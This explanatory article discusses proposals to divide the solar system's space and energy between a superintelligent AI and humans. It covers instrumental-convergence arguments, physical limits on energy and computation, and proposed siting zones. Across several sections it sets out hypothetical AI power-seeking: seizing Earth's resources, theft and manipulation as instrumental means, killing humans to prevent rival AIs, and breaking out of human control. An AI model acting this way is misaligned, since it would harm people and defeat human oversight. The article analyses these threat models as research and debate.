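# Dividing space and resources between advanced AI and humans

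## What partition means and the physics behind it

Partition means dividing places and resources between AI systems and humans, with each side using only its own. The idea mainly concerns superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. Such a system could design and run mines, power plants and factories without human help, and it would need somewhere to put them. Deep rock, the asteroids and the outer solar system are common candidates because few or no humans use them.

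One simple rule would let an AI mine asteroids but not the surface of the Earth. The AI would send machinery to an asteroid, dig out metal, and make solar collectors, computers and more machinery, which would then go to the next asteroid. This is a small example of industrial expansion, the fast growth of factories, power plants and computers that AI builds and runs. Humans would keep all the fields, rivers and mines they had before.

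The boundary is the line between the two sides, and the asteroid rule defines it by place. A rule could also define it by resource, for example by granting the AI all the sunlight that would have missed the Earth. Or it could define it by permitted effects, letting the AI build anywhere as long as it adds no more than an agreed amount of heat to the Earth. The choice matters even in the simple case, where it is unclear whether a mine three kilometres down counts as "the surface". A sheet of solar collectors between the Earth and the Sun would break no rule about mining, but it would shade the Earth. Economists call this an externality, an effect of one side's activity on the other side without its consent. Heat and debris can also cross a boundary.

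### Why very different goals lead to the same resources

Partition is meant to avoid a conflict over matter and energy. The reason for such a conflict needs explaining, since most goals people might give an AI have nothing to do with territory.

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would act on drives to acquire resources and use them efficiently unless something explicitly countered these drives. His example, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computers to run its search, and it would play better with money for books and tutors. It therefore has a reason to get more of both, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid breaking into other people's computers or robbing a bank. It also has a reason to hurry,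 because it can use resources for longer if it gets them early, and rivals can't take them first.

Omohundro argues that because most resources are in space, an AI with almost any goal has a reason to go there. It also has a reason to obtain resources that others already hold, and the means he lists include trade, manipulation, theft and murder. Partition would let the AI expand into space but prevent it from taking what others hold.

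In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so we can't assume that a superintelligence will have modest or humane goals. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Acquiring resources is one such aim, because an agent with mature technology can turn matter and free energy (energy able to do work) into faster computers, backup systems, defences, or whatever else its goal requires.

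Bostrom thinks that even an AI with no rivals would have reason to keep acquiring resources after it seemed to have enough. In one case that bears directly on partition, a superintelligence cares only about what happens on its home planet. It would still have reason to harvest resources from elsewhere, because it could use them to compute better plans for the planet and to build stronger defences around it. Even an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could go on checking that it had counted correctly, as long as checking didn't require it to give up anything it cared about. Expansion also becomes easier as technology improves. Once an agent can build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that makes copies of itself, it needs to launch only one, and the copies can continue the expansion.

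He notes, however, that an agent without cheap space technology may find expansion not worth the investment, and one that starts late may find that competitors have taken everything. The thesis also does not predict which plans an agent would choose. Both writers reason about idealised agents that pursue a goal as effectively as they can. How closely a real AI system resembles such an agent is an empirical question.

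If the reasoning holds, humans are in the way because they are made of matter, and live on more of it, that an AI could use. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, recount a speculation by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. The AI would do this without any hostility toward humans. It is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from what its developers intended, but only because they wanted a proof and an intact planet and its goal includes only the proof.

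### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that AI and humans could live apart may mean any of these:

1. An AI would stay away from human places unasked.
2. An AI could be made or persuaded to stay away.
3. Humans should want such a division.

The physicist Frank Tipler asserted in 2015 that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will simply leave humanity alone, according to Benson-Tilsen and Soares. If his forecast is right, an AI would stay away unasked, and nobody would have to design or negotiate anything. The forecast depends on the AI's goals and on what it would lose by sparing the Earth.

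Humans might get an AI to stay away either by design or by persuasion. Engineers might build the restriction into the system's goals before it has any power. Failing that, governments or companies might offer an AI that already has power a reason to agree. Omohundro recommends working on both cooperative goals and a legal and enforcement structure like the one humans use on each other. Bostrom allows that someone might arrange matters so that an AI best serves its own ends by promoting human welfare, but he warns that its behavior would change as soon as the arrangement stopped serving those ends.

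Whether humans should want a division is a question of value, and it already comes up in a mild form. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) proposes that Google put AI chips on solar-powered satellites, and lists a smaller impact on land and water among the benefits. The proposal reflects only a judgement that some things are better done elsewhere, not an attempt to contain an AI. With superintelligence, the same judgement covers much more, since the AI's share could be most of the solar system.

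People can hold any one of these views without the others. Someone who thinks no one can engineer a way to enforce a division may still want one. Someone else may expect an AI to choose to stay among the asteroids, yet think that humans should have had them. The views also depend on different evidence. A survey of asteroid metals helps predict what an AI would do unprompted, but is barely relevant to whether a training method works.

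### How much energy there is

All three claims run into the same few physical quantities. Power comes in watts, and one watt is one joule of energy per second.

The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, according to the International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015), which set standard values for astronomers. At one astronomical unit (AU), the mean distance from the Earth to the Sun or about 150 million kilometres, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to each square metre that faces it. Multiplying this by the area of a sphere with that radius gives the same total output.

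The Earth catches very little of this. Its surface has four times the area of the disc that intercepts sunlight, so the average at the top of the atmosphere is about 340 watts per square metre. Clouds, ice and other bright surfaces reflect 29% of it. According to NASA's *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget*, the planet absorbs the remaining 240 or so watts per square metre. Over the Earth's 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, that comes to 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, or about one part in three billion of what the Sun emits.

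The 240 watts is not quite constant. Loeb, Thorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging hemispheric asymmetry of Earth's radiation*, used satellite measurements to show that absorbed sunlight rose by about 0.83 watts per square metre per decade between 2001 and 2024. Over the whole planet, each decade's rise is roughly twenty times humanity's total energy use.

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. World energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026); an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules, and spread over a year the total works out at 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. The International Energy Agency (IEA) arrived at 655 exajoules, or 2.1 × 10¹³ watts, as Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) reports. The gap is too small to matter here. The Earth absorbs some 6,000 times as much power as people use, and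 the Sun emits about 19 trillion times as much. (Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give a ratio of more than 100 trillion, but they compare the Sun with electricity production only.)

### Where the energy goes

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, so a chip that draws 500 watts gives off about 500 watts of heat. The think tank Ember estimates that two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat. The other third drives cars, lights rooms and runs chips, but nearly all of it then becomes heat too, in brakes, walls and wires. A little escapes as light or radio waves, and a little stays stored, as in a lifted weight.

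On the ground a machine can pass this waste heat to air or water. In space there is neither. As Hein (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, points out, a spacecraft can get rid of heat without losing mass only by radiating it, and for that it needs large surfaces facing open space. Each square metre of an ideal radiating surface gives off

P = σT⁴

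watts, where T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴. Real materials give off somewhat less. The fourth power makes the law steep: a surface at twice the temperature radiates sixteen times as much heat. At 300 K, a warm room, the formula gives 460 watts per square metre. Hein expects advanced radiators to shed about a kilowatt per kilogram in the near future, so a 100-megawatt computer in space would need about 100 tonnes of them.

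The same law sets the temperature of planets. To stay at a steady temperature, the Earth has to radiate the 240 watts per square metre that it absorbs. For that amount, the formula gives a T of 255 K, or −18 °C, close to the −20 °C that NASA gives for the Earth as seen from space. The ground is warmer, about 15 °C on average, because greenhouse gases absorb heat on its way up and send part of it back. Any heat that industry adds also has to be radiated to space, which makes the planet warmer.

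### The least energy a computation needs

Much of what an AI would do with energy is compute, and physics sets a floor under the cost of one step in computing. To erase a bit is to reset it to a standard value whatever it held before. Two possible pasts then lead to one present, the memory has lost information, and the surroundings must gain at least as much disorder in exchange. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that this costs at least

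E = kT ln 2

of heat per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Today's computers use about a billion times more, according to Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*.

Most of that billionfold improvement is out of reach for conventional chips. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) added up the energy such chips must spend on switching transistors, charging the wires between them and leaking current. Reliability alone raises the energy needed for a switch to ten or a hundred times the theoretical minimum, since a barely stable bit flips by accident. Their best estimate of the maximum efficiency is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about two hundred times better than the chips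 of 2023. Each operation would still use about 70,000 times the theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit.

Landauer's formula sets a minimum energy only for erasing information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use much less energy than a conventional one. Ho and colleagues leave such machines out of their estimate. Practical ones would still have to erase some information, if only to correct errors.

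Because the energy needed per erasure falls with T, a joule allows more erasures in a colder place. Some writers have therefore suggested that advanced civilisations may be lying dormant until the universe cools. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) rebuts that idea. Its central point is that the basic resource for computing is negentropy, meaning any departure from complete disorder, and that energy is only a convenient measure of it.

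A colder surface radiates less heat, so it needs more area to shed the same amount. The table applies both formulas to ideal surfaces that radiate from one side.

| Temperature | Heat radiated per m² | Radiator area for 2 × 10¹³ W (humanity's use) | Landauer limit per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 460 W | 44,000 km² | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J |
| 150 K | 29 W | 700,000 km² | 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ J |
| 30 K | 0.046 W | 435 million km² | 2.9 × 10⁻²² J |

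The last area is about 85% of the Earth's surface. An AI working at the Landauer limit gets ten times as many erasures from each joule at 30 K as at 300 K. But each square metre of radiator sheds only one ten-thousandth as much heat, so it supports one-thousandth as many erasures per second. An AI that is short of energy therefore does better somewhere cold, while one that is short of building material or in a hurry does better somewhere warm.

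### Growth

A quantity that grows by a constant proportion follows

D = D₀·e^(rt)

where D₀ is the amount at the start, r the growth rate and t the time. Its doubling time is ln 2 / r, or 0.69 divided by the rate. (For growth of g per year, r is ln(1 + g), which for small rates is nearly g itself.) D can stand for energy use, or equally for the number of factories or computers.

World energy demand has grown six-fold in 75 years, according to the Energy Institute. That is a growth rate r of about 2.4% a year, which doubles demand every 29 years. Growth in 2025 was slower, at 1.3% according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*, and at that rate demand would double in 54 years. Electricity demand grew by about 3%, which would double it in 23 years. Data centres' electricity use grew by 17%, which would double it in 4.4 years, and use by AI-focused centres grew faster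 still, according to the agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

Repeated doubling quickly produces very large increases. Humanity's present energy use would have to double fewer than 13 times to match the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, and 44 times to match the entire output of the Sun. At the average growth rate of the past 75 years, it would reach the first level in about 360 years and the second in about 1,280. If all energy use grew as fast as data centres' energy use did in 2025, it would reach them in about 55 and 195 years.

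## Where an AI could be sent: proposals from deserts to deep space

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and of the rocket company Blue Origin, argues that growing energy use is a reason to move heavy industry off the Earth. If energy use grows by 3% a year, he said in 2016, people will have to cover all the land with solar cells within a few hundred years, according to Business Insider's *Jeff Bezos thinks that to save the planet we'll need to move all heavy industry to space*. A rough calculation supports this. Sunlight on the ground averages roughly 190 watts per square metre over day and night, so panels that convert a fifth of it would yield about 5.7 × 10¹⁵ watts from all the Earth's land. That is some 280 times what humanity uses now. Energy use would reach that level in about 190 years at 3% growth, or about 440 years at the 1.3% growth of 2025.

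Bezos wants factories in space, where resources are more plentiful, and Earth "zoned residential and light industrial". He gives the example of chip factories, which could send their small, light products down to Earth. By 2019 he was also describing people living near Earth in rotating stations that copy its cities, as Axios' *Bezos dreams of our space future* (2019) reports. In June 2026 he told a conference in Paris that all polluting industry should move to the Moon, according to The News International's *Jeff Bezos says Moon colonies could save Earth* (2026).

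This proposal shares the idea of moving industry off the Earth by zoning, but it isn't yet a partition between humans and AI, because humans own the factories and can go wherever they like. It also shows a possible conflict, since people who want to live in orbit and build on the Moon can't also give those places to AI.

### Moravec's machines in space

In *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) and later in his book *Robot* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec had already described a similar division in which the industrial zone belonged to intelligent machines.

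In Moravec's forecast, costs push the machines outward in stages. The first fully automated companies operate near cities, like the firms they grew out of. Once they employ nobody, they can move to cheaper sites that people find too hot, cold, dry, poisonous, remote or far underground. Humans, who alone can vote, then put high taxes on large and dangerous plants on Earth. Meanwhile, competition forces companies into ever larger research projects, which are cheaper to run in space. A company would launch a small "seed" colony to an asteroid or a small moon, where it would use local material to grow to almost any size and radio new product designs home. Moravec thought Earth's Moon might be off limits, especially to anyone who would change how it looks.

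His boundary applies to people too. Humans on Earth could improve their health, strength and intelligence within broad limits. Anyone who wanted to go further, for instance by becoming a machine, would have to give up their legal status as a human, their vote, their income and their right to live on Earth. In return they would get enough money to set up a home in space.

On Earth, the companies behave because their designers have built corporate law into their motives. Moravec expected this restraint to weaken with distance. If a company fails and leaves a research division on an asteroid, the division no longer has customers or taxes. It rarely meets a situation that its built-in laws cover, and it redesigns itself with no voters to direct the changes. In 1995 he called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife", according to Elon University's collection of early predictions.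 In *The Age of Robots*, machines in space also compete with each other. One that falls behind its neighbours is likely to become their raw material, and the whole frontier develops faster than Earth.

Moravec considered a defence in which the law-abiding companies would protect the planet together, but he didn't expect the arrangement to hold. "The genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever," he wrote in *Robot*, and he predicted that something from space would sooner or later "come back to bite". Fehlinger's mailing-list post *Re: Disquieting transhumanism* (2001) quotes the passage. This prospect seems to have bothered Moravec less than it might bother others. He thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children and heirs, as The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) recounts, though he also mused that people might end up like animals in a nature preserve.

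Enforcement is the weak point of Moravec's scheme. The tax pushes companies off the planet only if voters can collect it from machines that far surpass them. Moravec relies on the machines' built-in laws to keep them paying, so his scheme needs much the same success in shaping an AI's goals that would make a partition less urgent.

### Economies that drift apart

*Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, a post on the forum LessWrong about artificial superintelligence (ASI), leaves out the taxes. It describes an economy as a set of regions with goods, money and information flowing between them. It compares a superintelligence to a black hole because money and computers flow in, but little that human markets can use comes out. The AI also does business too fast, and in ways too complicated, for people to take part.

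The two economies then separate because the AI gains less and less from serving human customers and comes to want things that people don't value. Each side also specialises in what it cares about, and people put up barriers to protect their livelihoods. The author expects the AI's hardware to move to orbiting platforms, deep-ocean installations and converted asteroids, while people go back to care work, crafts, farming and other things they do for one another. It might seem to their descendants as if superintelligence had never happened.

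On this account, trying to keep the AI inside the human economy is the most dangerous option. An AI that can't use other resources has to compete for the ones humans need, and the author thinks it would eventually break out anyway, with more violence than if people had let it go.

The author doesn't say what the AI would want, and uses made-up names such as "hyperwaffles" to make the point that humans wouldn't understand it. That may be true, but anything the AI makes will require matter and energy, which Omohundro and Bostrom expected almost any AI to want. Even if the AI and human economies stopped trading with each other, they could still need the same sunlight.

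Several readers pressed this point in the replies. One noted that for anyone starting on Earth, resources are harder to get in space than on the planet. Another thought it at least as likely that a young superintelligence would block out the Sun for "a year or ten" to gain computing power before learning how to manage without doing so. The author answered that Earth has just 0.0003% of the solar system's mass, so it needs to be only slightly harder to take apart than the rest.

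That figure is correct, but nearly all the other mass is in the Sun. The Earth has about 0.2% of the mass outside the Sun, and Jupiter and Saturn have most of the rest. The main asteroid belt has only about 0.04% of the Earth's mass, but asteroids have weak gravity. Lifting a kilogram off the Earth for good takes at least 63 megajoules, while lifting one off Ceres, the largest asteroid, takes about 0.13. An AI therefore has a good reason to go to the asteroids if it wants a moderate amount of metal in space, but to come back to Earth if it wants as much rock and metal as possible.

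The author accepts that separation would fail under any of three conditions:

1. The AI runs short of resources early on, before it has developed alternatives.
2. Something it can't replace exists only where humans live.
3. Its goals specifically require using up things that humans value.

The author considers all three unlikely, but the first looks more like the normal case, since any AI built in the near future will start out in data centres on Earth that share a grid with humans. The author concedes that the transition "would be extremely dangerous" and that nothing guarantees humanity would survive it. The author thinks it would be best not to build a superintelligence at all, but argues that the theory still matters because someone will almost certainly build one by accident.

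The separation would also limit what humans could safely do afterward. If they tried to build a second superintelligence to serve their own economy, the first might start to treat human territory as a threat. Both sides would therefore have to commit themselves in advance.

### Selling land and rock to an AI

An AI that can't yet leave Earth needs a place on it. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a world with three kinds of zone. Machine zones contain robot-run factories and computers and no biological life. In mixed zones, humans live alongside robots, uploaded minds and hybrids of these. Human-only zones ban technologically enhanced organisms and machines with general intelligence at or above the human level. Life there is much like today's, but richer and healthier.

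This world depends on property rights. The human-only zones exist because groups of people agreed early on never to sell property there to non-humans. In the mixed zones, land is the only thing humans own that the machines want to buy, so most landowners have sold a little in exchange for a guaranteed income for themselves and their descendants.

Tegmark offers this as one scenario among twelve, and he doubts that it would last. The machines don't need humans, so it is unclear why they would keep respecting human property. Even if they did, they could buy the land. A superintelligence could persuade people to sell, or encourage political campaigns to lift the ban in human-only zones, and a parent with a dying child might well sell to save the child. The human zones could therefore shrink even if every sale were voluntary.

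Jared Reser, who writes about AI designs modelled on the brain, wants such sales to happen, mostly underground, and would offer AI the Earth's crust, mantle and core. He thinks an AI will want matter to turn into computers more than anything else, and won't be tempted by human bodies or property if it has plenty of unused matter. He also thinks an AI would sooner go to another planet than destroy its creators, but that leaving will take time, and the matter underground is available in the meantime.

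He argues for going underground partly because machines don't need oxygen, sunlight or living things. Rock would give them minerals, steady temperatures and protection from radiation, storms, meteors, nuclear war and human interference. Geothermal plants, and perhaps fusion reactors, would let them stop using the human power grid, which would remove another source of conflict. He also proposes selling AI systems land that people barely use, including deserts, steep mountainsides, volcanic zones, contaminated sites and Antarctica, where the cold could cool the hardware. The AI would buy the land as a legal person or through human representatives, and the money could pay for human welfare around the world. He adds that developers could reward AI systems in training for preferring such resources.

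Reser concedes that early digging might run into human infrastructure, that large underground computers would produce a lot of waste heat, and that large excavations might disturb groundwater or destabilize the crust.

An AI moving underground would have to start near the surface, where the human uses are. Wiseman, Menefee and colleagues write in *Zoning the Subsurface* that the United States alone has millions of miles of underground pipelines and hundreds of thousands of waste-disposal wells. They also argue that the tiny openings in rock, which people need for storing carbon dioxide, water and energy, are becoming scarce. They call for national and regional planning because underground property rights are so poorly defined, and in many places it isn't clear who could sell the space to an AI. Antarctica would be even harder to obtain, because a 1991 protocol to the Antarctic Treaty bans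 mining and no country's claim to ownership is generally accepted. Scientists also work at dozens of stations there, although Reser writes that people don't use any of the continent.

Much of what he would sell is also out of reach. Rock gets roughly 25 to 30 °C hotter with each kilometre of depth. The deepest hole ever drilled, on Russia's Kola Peninsula, reached 12.3 kilometres, where the rock was about 180 °C. The mantle typically starts about 35 kilometres below the continents, and the core reaches more than 5,000 °C, far hotter than any known electronics can survive.

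Power is also a constraint. The Earth stores an enormous amount of heat, and Reser calls geothermal energy inexhaustible, but the heat flows out at only about 4.7 × 10¹³ watts, a little over twice humanity's energy use. An AI could draw down the stored heat faster, but rock conducts heat slowly, so the rock around each well would cool. A geothermal plant also needs something colder than its heat source, and everything nearby deep underground is hot. The plant therefore has to send its waste heat upward, toward the side of the boundary where people live.

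### The sites compared

The table compares these places. Its sunlight figures for Earth are averages over the whole year, including nights, while those for space assume a panel facing the Sun.

| Site | Power available | Cooling | Signal delay, one way | Present human use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot desert | About 250 W/m² of sunlight | Hot air, little water | Up to about 0.1 s | Herding, mining, towns, solar farms |
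| Antarctic interior | About 130 W/m² of sunlight, none in midwinter | Very cold air | Up to about 0.1 s | Research stations |
| Rock a few kilometres down | 0.09 W/m² of natural heat flow, plus stored heat and nuclear fuel | Slow conduction, or pipes to the surface | Up to about 0.1 s by cable | Wells, mines, waste and gas storage |
| Deep ocean | No sunlight; needs a cable or a reactor | Water at 2 to 4 °C | Up to about 0.1 s by cable | Communication cables, some fishing |
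| Earth orbit | 1,361 W/m², almost constant in some orbits | Radiation only | Up to about 0.14 s | More than 10,000 satellites |
| Moon | 1,361 W/m² for about two weeks in four | Radiation only | 1.3 s | Probes and landers, planned bases |
| Asteroid belt (2.7 AU) | 187 W/m² | Radiation only | 14 to 31 minutes | Occasional probes |
| Outer solar system (30 AU) | 1.5 W/m² | Radiation only, in very cold surroundings | About 4 hours | A few passing probes |

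Humans already have something to lose in most of the places an AI could reach soonest. Deserts get good sunlight, but they also have towns and herders. The deep ocean is excellent for cooling but has no sunlight. Earth orbit has plenty of power, and companies are already moving in. Slashdot's *Google Signs Deal With Blue Origin to Send Satellite Data Centers Into Orbit* (2026) reports that Google has hired Blue Origin to launch AI satellites that each hold about one data-centre rack.

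Communication delay limits the kind of work an AI could do at each site. An AI anywhere on Earth or in orbit could hold a conversation or control a machine in a human city. Replies from the Moon would arrive at least 2.6 seconds late, which is awkward but workable. Replies from the asteroid belt would take between half an hour and an hour, so an AI there could send back designs and research, as Moravec imagined, but couldn't drive a car or assist a surgeon on Earth. If humans want AI for quick services, some of it has to stay on their side of the boundary.

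### The outer solar system

Neptune orbits 30 AU from the Sun, about as far out as any of these proposals would need to go. Almost nobody would miss anything there if it were given to an AI, and the cold is sometimes an added attraction because computing takes less energy at low temperatures.

Sunlight spreads over a sphere, so it weakens with the square of the distance. At 30 AU it is 1/900 as strong as at the Earth, or 1.5 watts per square metre. Like the Earth, a black ball with no power source of its own settles at the temperature where it radiates as much as it absorbs:

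T = (S / 4σ)^(1/4)

where S is the strength of the sunlight and σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant. With S at 1.5 the result is 51 K, or −222 °C. At that temperature the Landauer limit is 4.9 × 10⁻²² joules per bit, about a sixth of its value at 300 K.

A working computer gives off heat, so it can't stay as cold as a passive ball. A flat black sheet that faces the Sun, uses all the sunlight it catches for computing and radiates from both sides would settle at 331 K at 1 AU and 60 K at 30 AU. At the Landauer limit, it could erase 5.5 times as many bits per joule at 30 AU as at 1 AU. But it would catch only 1/900 as much energy, so each square metre would do about 1/160 as much computing.

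To collect the 2 × 10¹³ watts that humanity uses, a perfect solar collector would need about 15,000 square kilometres at 1 AU and 13 million at 30 AU, nearly the area of Antarctica. An AI could avoid this by bringing nuclear fuel or finding some there, since Neptune contains a lot of hydrogen, but it would still need radiators. A 100-megawatt computer running at 60 K needs about 136 square kilometres of one-sided radiator, compared with 0.22 at 300 K. Running warmer would reduce the radiator area, but the AI would lose the advantage of computing at low temperature.

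That advantage is also small for hardware like today's. Even the most efficient conventional chips that Ho and colleagues thought possible would use far more energy than the Landauer limit, and much of that energy use wouldn't fall in proportion to temperature. So the cold alone is a weak reason for an AI to move out there soon.

The distance would also cause problems. Voyager 2, the only spacecraft to have visited Neptune, took twelve years to get there. A radio signal takes a little over four hours, so people who ordered the AI to stop would wait more than eight hours to learn whether it had obeyed. If the AI were spread around Neptune's orbit, a message between two opposite points would also take more than eight hours. Its parts would have to make many decisions separately, and might come to behave like several AIs.

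An AI sent to "the far side of the solar system" would not stay there, because everything orbits the Sun and closer objects go round faster. The time for one orbit in years is the distance from the Sun in AU raised to the power 1.5, which gives 4.4 years for an asteroid at 2.7 AU and 164 years for an object at 30 AU. The Earth takes one year, so it keeps overtaking both. The asteroid's distance from the Earth goes from 1.7 AU to 3.7 AU and back every 15 or 16 months. The object at 30 AU is behind the Sun about once a year and on the Earth's side six months later, but its distance from the Earth only varies between 29 and 31 AU.

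One point on the Earth's orbit does stay opposite the Earth, across the Sun. It is a poor place to send an AI because it is only 17 light-minutes away, it gets as much sunlight as the Earth, and the Sun permanently hides it from telescopes on the ground. Anything there would also drift away unless it kept correcting its course.

A boundary in space would work better as a minimum distance from the Sun or a list of named bodies, though the distance rule still has awkward cases. Halley's Comet, for example, travels from beyond Neptune's orbit to inside Venus's and back about every 76 years. An AI that settled on it while it was far out would later enter the human zone without breaking any rule about where it could build.

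## Whether an AI would leave Earth alone unasked

Frank Tipler forecasts that powerful AI will leave humans alone. A similar view is popular among effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. They expect AI to leave humans alone because the solar system is so much larger than the Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that this difference in size has almost no bearing on whether AI would do so. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that a superintelligence could kill everyone.

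### The price of Earth's sunlight

Suppose a superintelligence builds a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors that orbit the Sun and capture much of its light. To keep the Earth lit, it has to leave a gap. The Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is the Earth's radius. By the time the Sun's light reaches the Earth's distance d, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth's share is therefore

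πR² / (4πd²) = (R / 2d)²

The Earth has a radius of 6,371 kilometres and orbits 149.6 million kilometres from the Sun, so it receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or about one part in 2.2 billion. A real swarm of solar collectors would need to leave a larger gap than this for the Earth's sunlight, since the collectors and the Earth move at different speeds.

Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. The same share of his $170 billion is $77. Arnault would never miss $77, but that gives him no reason to send it to a stranger. Similarly, an AI that leaves a gap has slightly less energy for everything else it wants, so it does better to close the gap unless it also wants something the gap provides.

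An AI that cared about people wouldn't need a large solar system to look after them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone alive, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Yudkowsky concludes that whether an AI would leave Earth alone depends almost entirely on its goals and very little on the size of the solar system.

The comparison with Arnault isn't exact, because humans would be asking to keep sunlight they already have. Many people who wouldn't give a stranger $77 also wouldn't steal $77 from one. But an AI would make this distinction only if it cared about something besides its own energy supply, and whether it would care is the point in dispute.

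### Taking the Earth as well as the asteroids

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares considers why an AI would bother with the Earth when it could mine asteroids. He answers that it could do both, and that an indifferent AI would exploit the Earth as long as it gained more resources than it used in doing so, even if other places yielded far more.

Soares gives the energy in living things as an example. He and Benson-Tilsen earlier estimated it at about 10⁸ joules per square metre of land, roughly ten times the energy that area receives from sunlight in a day. The total over all the Earth's land is about 1.5 × 10²² joules, enough to cover humanity's present energy use for 24 years. An AI whose industry was still on the Earth might well want that energy. But a finished Dyson swarm would collect as much in about 40 millionths of a second, so burning the biosphere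 could matter only early in the AI's expansion. Later, the swarm itself is the greater danger, because the Earth would freeze if the swarm blocked its sunlight.

Humans might also be dangerous to leave alone, since they could build a second superintelligence to compete with the first. Soares thinks that killing everyone would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. In the comments on the post, Carl Shulman replies that several superintelligent police per human would use little energy compared with what the humans themselves use. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly argues that guarding against humans would take an AI with a strong enough advantage only a fraction of the resources it left them.

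Both replies assume the AI is already far stronger than humanity. An AI that is only slightly stronger, with all its hardware in data centres on Earth, has more to fear from people and fewer resources for watching them. The replies also describe an odd partition, in which the AI's police stay on the human side permanently.

### A theorem about indifferent agents

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a version of this argument mathematically. They divide the universe into regions, each of which can be in various states. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region, and some actions use up resources or produce new ones. When it stops, it scores each region's final state and adds up the scores:

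U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

where sᵢ is the final state of region i and Uᵢ is the score it gets. The agent picks whichever plan makes U largest. It is indifferent to a region if every state of that region gets the same score.

Suppose humans live in one region and the agent is indifferent to it. Suppose also that some set of actions in that region would yield more resources than it uses, as solar panels do when they return more energy than it took to make them. If the extra resources would let the agent achieve a higher total score in the other regions than it could without taking any resources from the human region, then every optimal plan takes resources from the human region.

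The result also covers an agent that cares slightly about the human region. Let Δ be the difference between the scores it gives to the best and worst states of that region. If the extra resources would let it score more than u + Δ elsewhere, every optimal plan still takes some. For an indifferent agent, Δ is zero and any gain is enough, but if the agent cares at all, the result applies only when the gain exceeds Δ.

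The theorem shows only that the agent takes something, but a toy example shows how it could take nearly everything. Each region contains a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If it is indifferent to the human region and there are enough 0s to change elsewhere, it destroys all the bits in the human region, or all but one. If it does care about the human region, it still destroys bits or turns 0s into 1s there until at most one 0 is left.

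These results depend on strong assumptions. The agent knows what every action will do and always finds the best plan. It has no rivals, and regions affect each other only through the resources it moves between them. It cares only about the final state, so the model doesn't cover an AI that wants to avoid killing people along the way, or one that is in a hurry.

Some philosophers doubt that results of this kind predict much about real systems. David Thorstad criticises several of them, including this one, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats an aim as convergent if an agent with randomly generated final goals would probably pursue it. The paper finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent aim, but concludes that the claim may predict little. Random goals represent complete ignorance of an AI's goals, whereas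 its developers at least know how they trained it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that most people sometimes pursue money or power, but not to a degree that would permanently disempower everyone else, so anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that an AI would go that far.

### Whether an AI could have enough

An AI might stop before it reached Earth because it already had everything it wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this possibility in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare an AI's goals to a person's. A diver who runs short of oxygen will fight to reach the surface, but people who have enough don't usually stockpile more. Most people would still accept more wealth or a chance to improve the world, so their preferences as a whole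 are never fully satisfied.

An AI with many goals would have a use for the rest of the universe if just one of those goals could never be fully satisfied, though a single power station might be enough for all the others. Even an AI with one modest goal might always find a use for more resources, as with Bostrom's AI, which could go on recounting its 32 paperclips.

A satisfiable AI could be dangerous too. It might want a whole galaxy, including the Earth. Even an AI that wanted only a few solar systems would have to start from the Earth, and its first mines and factories could make the planet uninhabitable.

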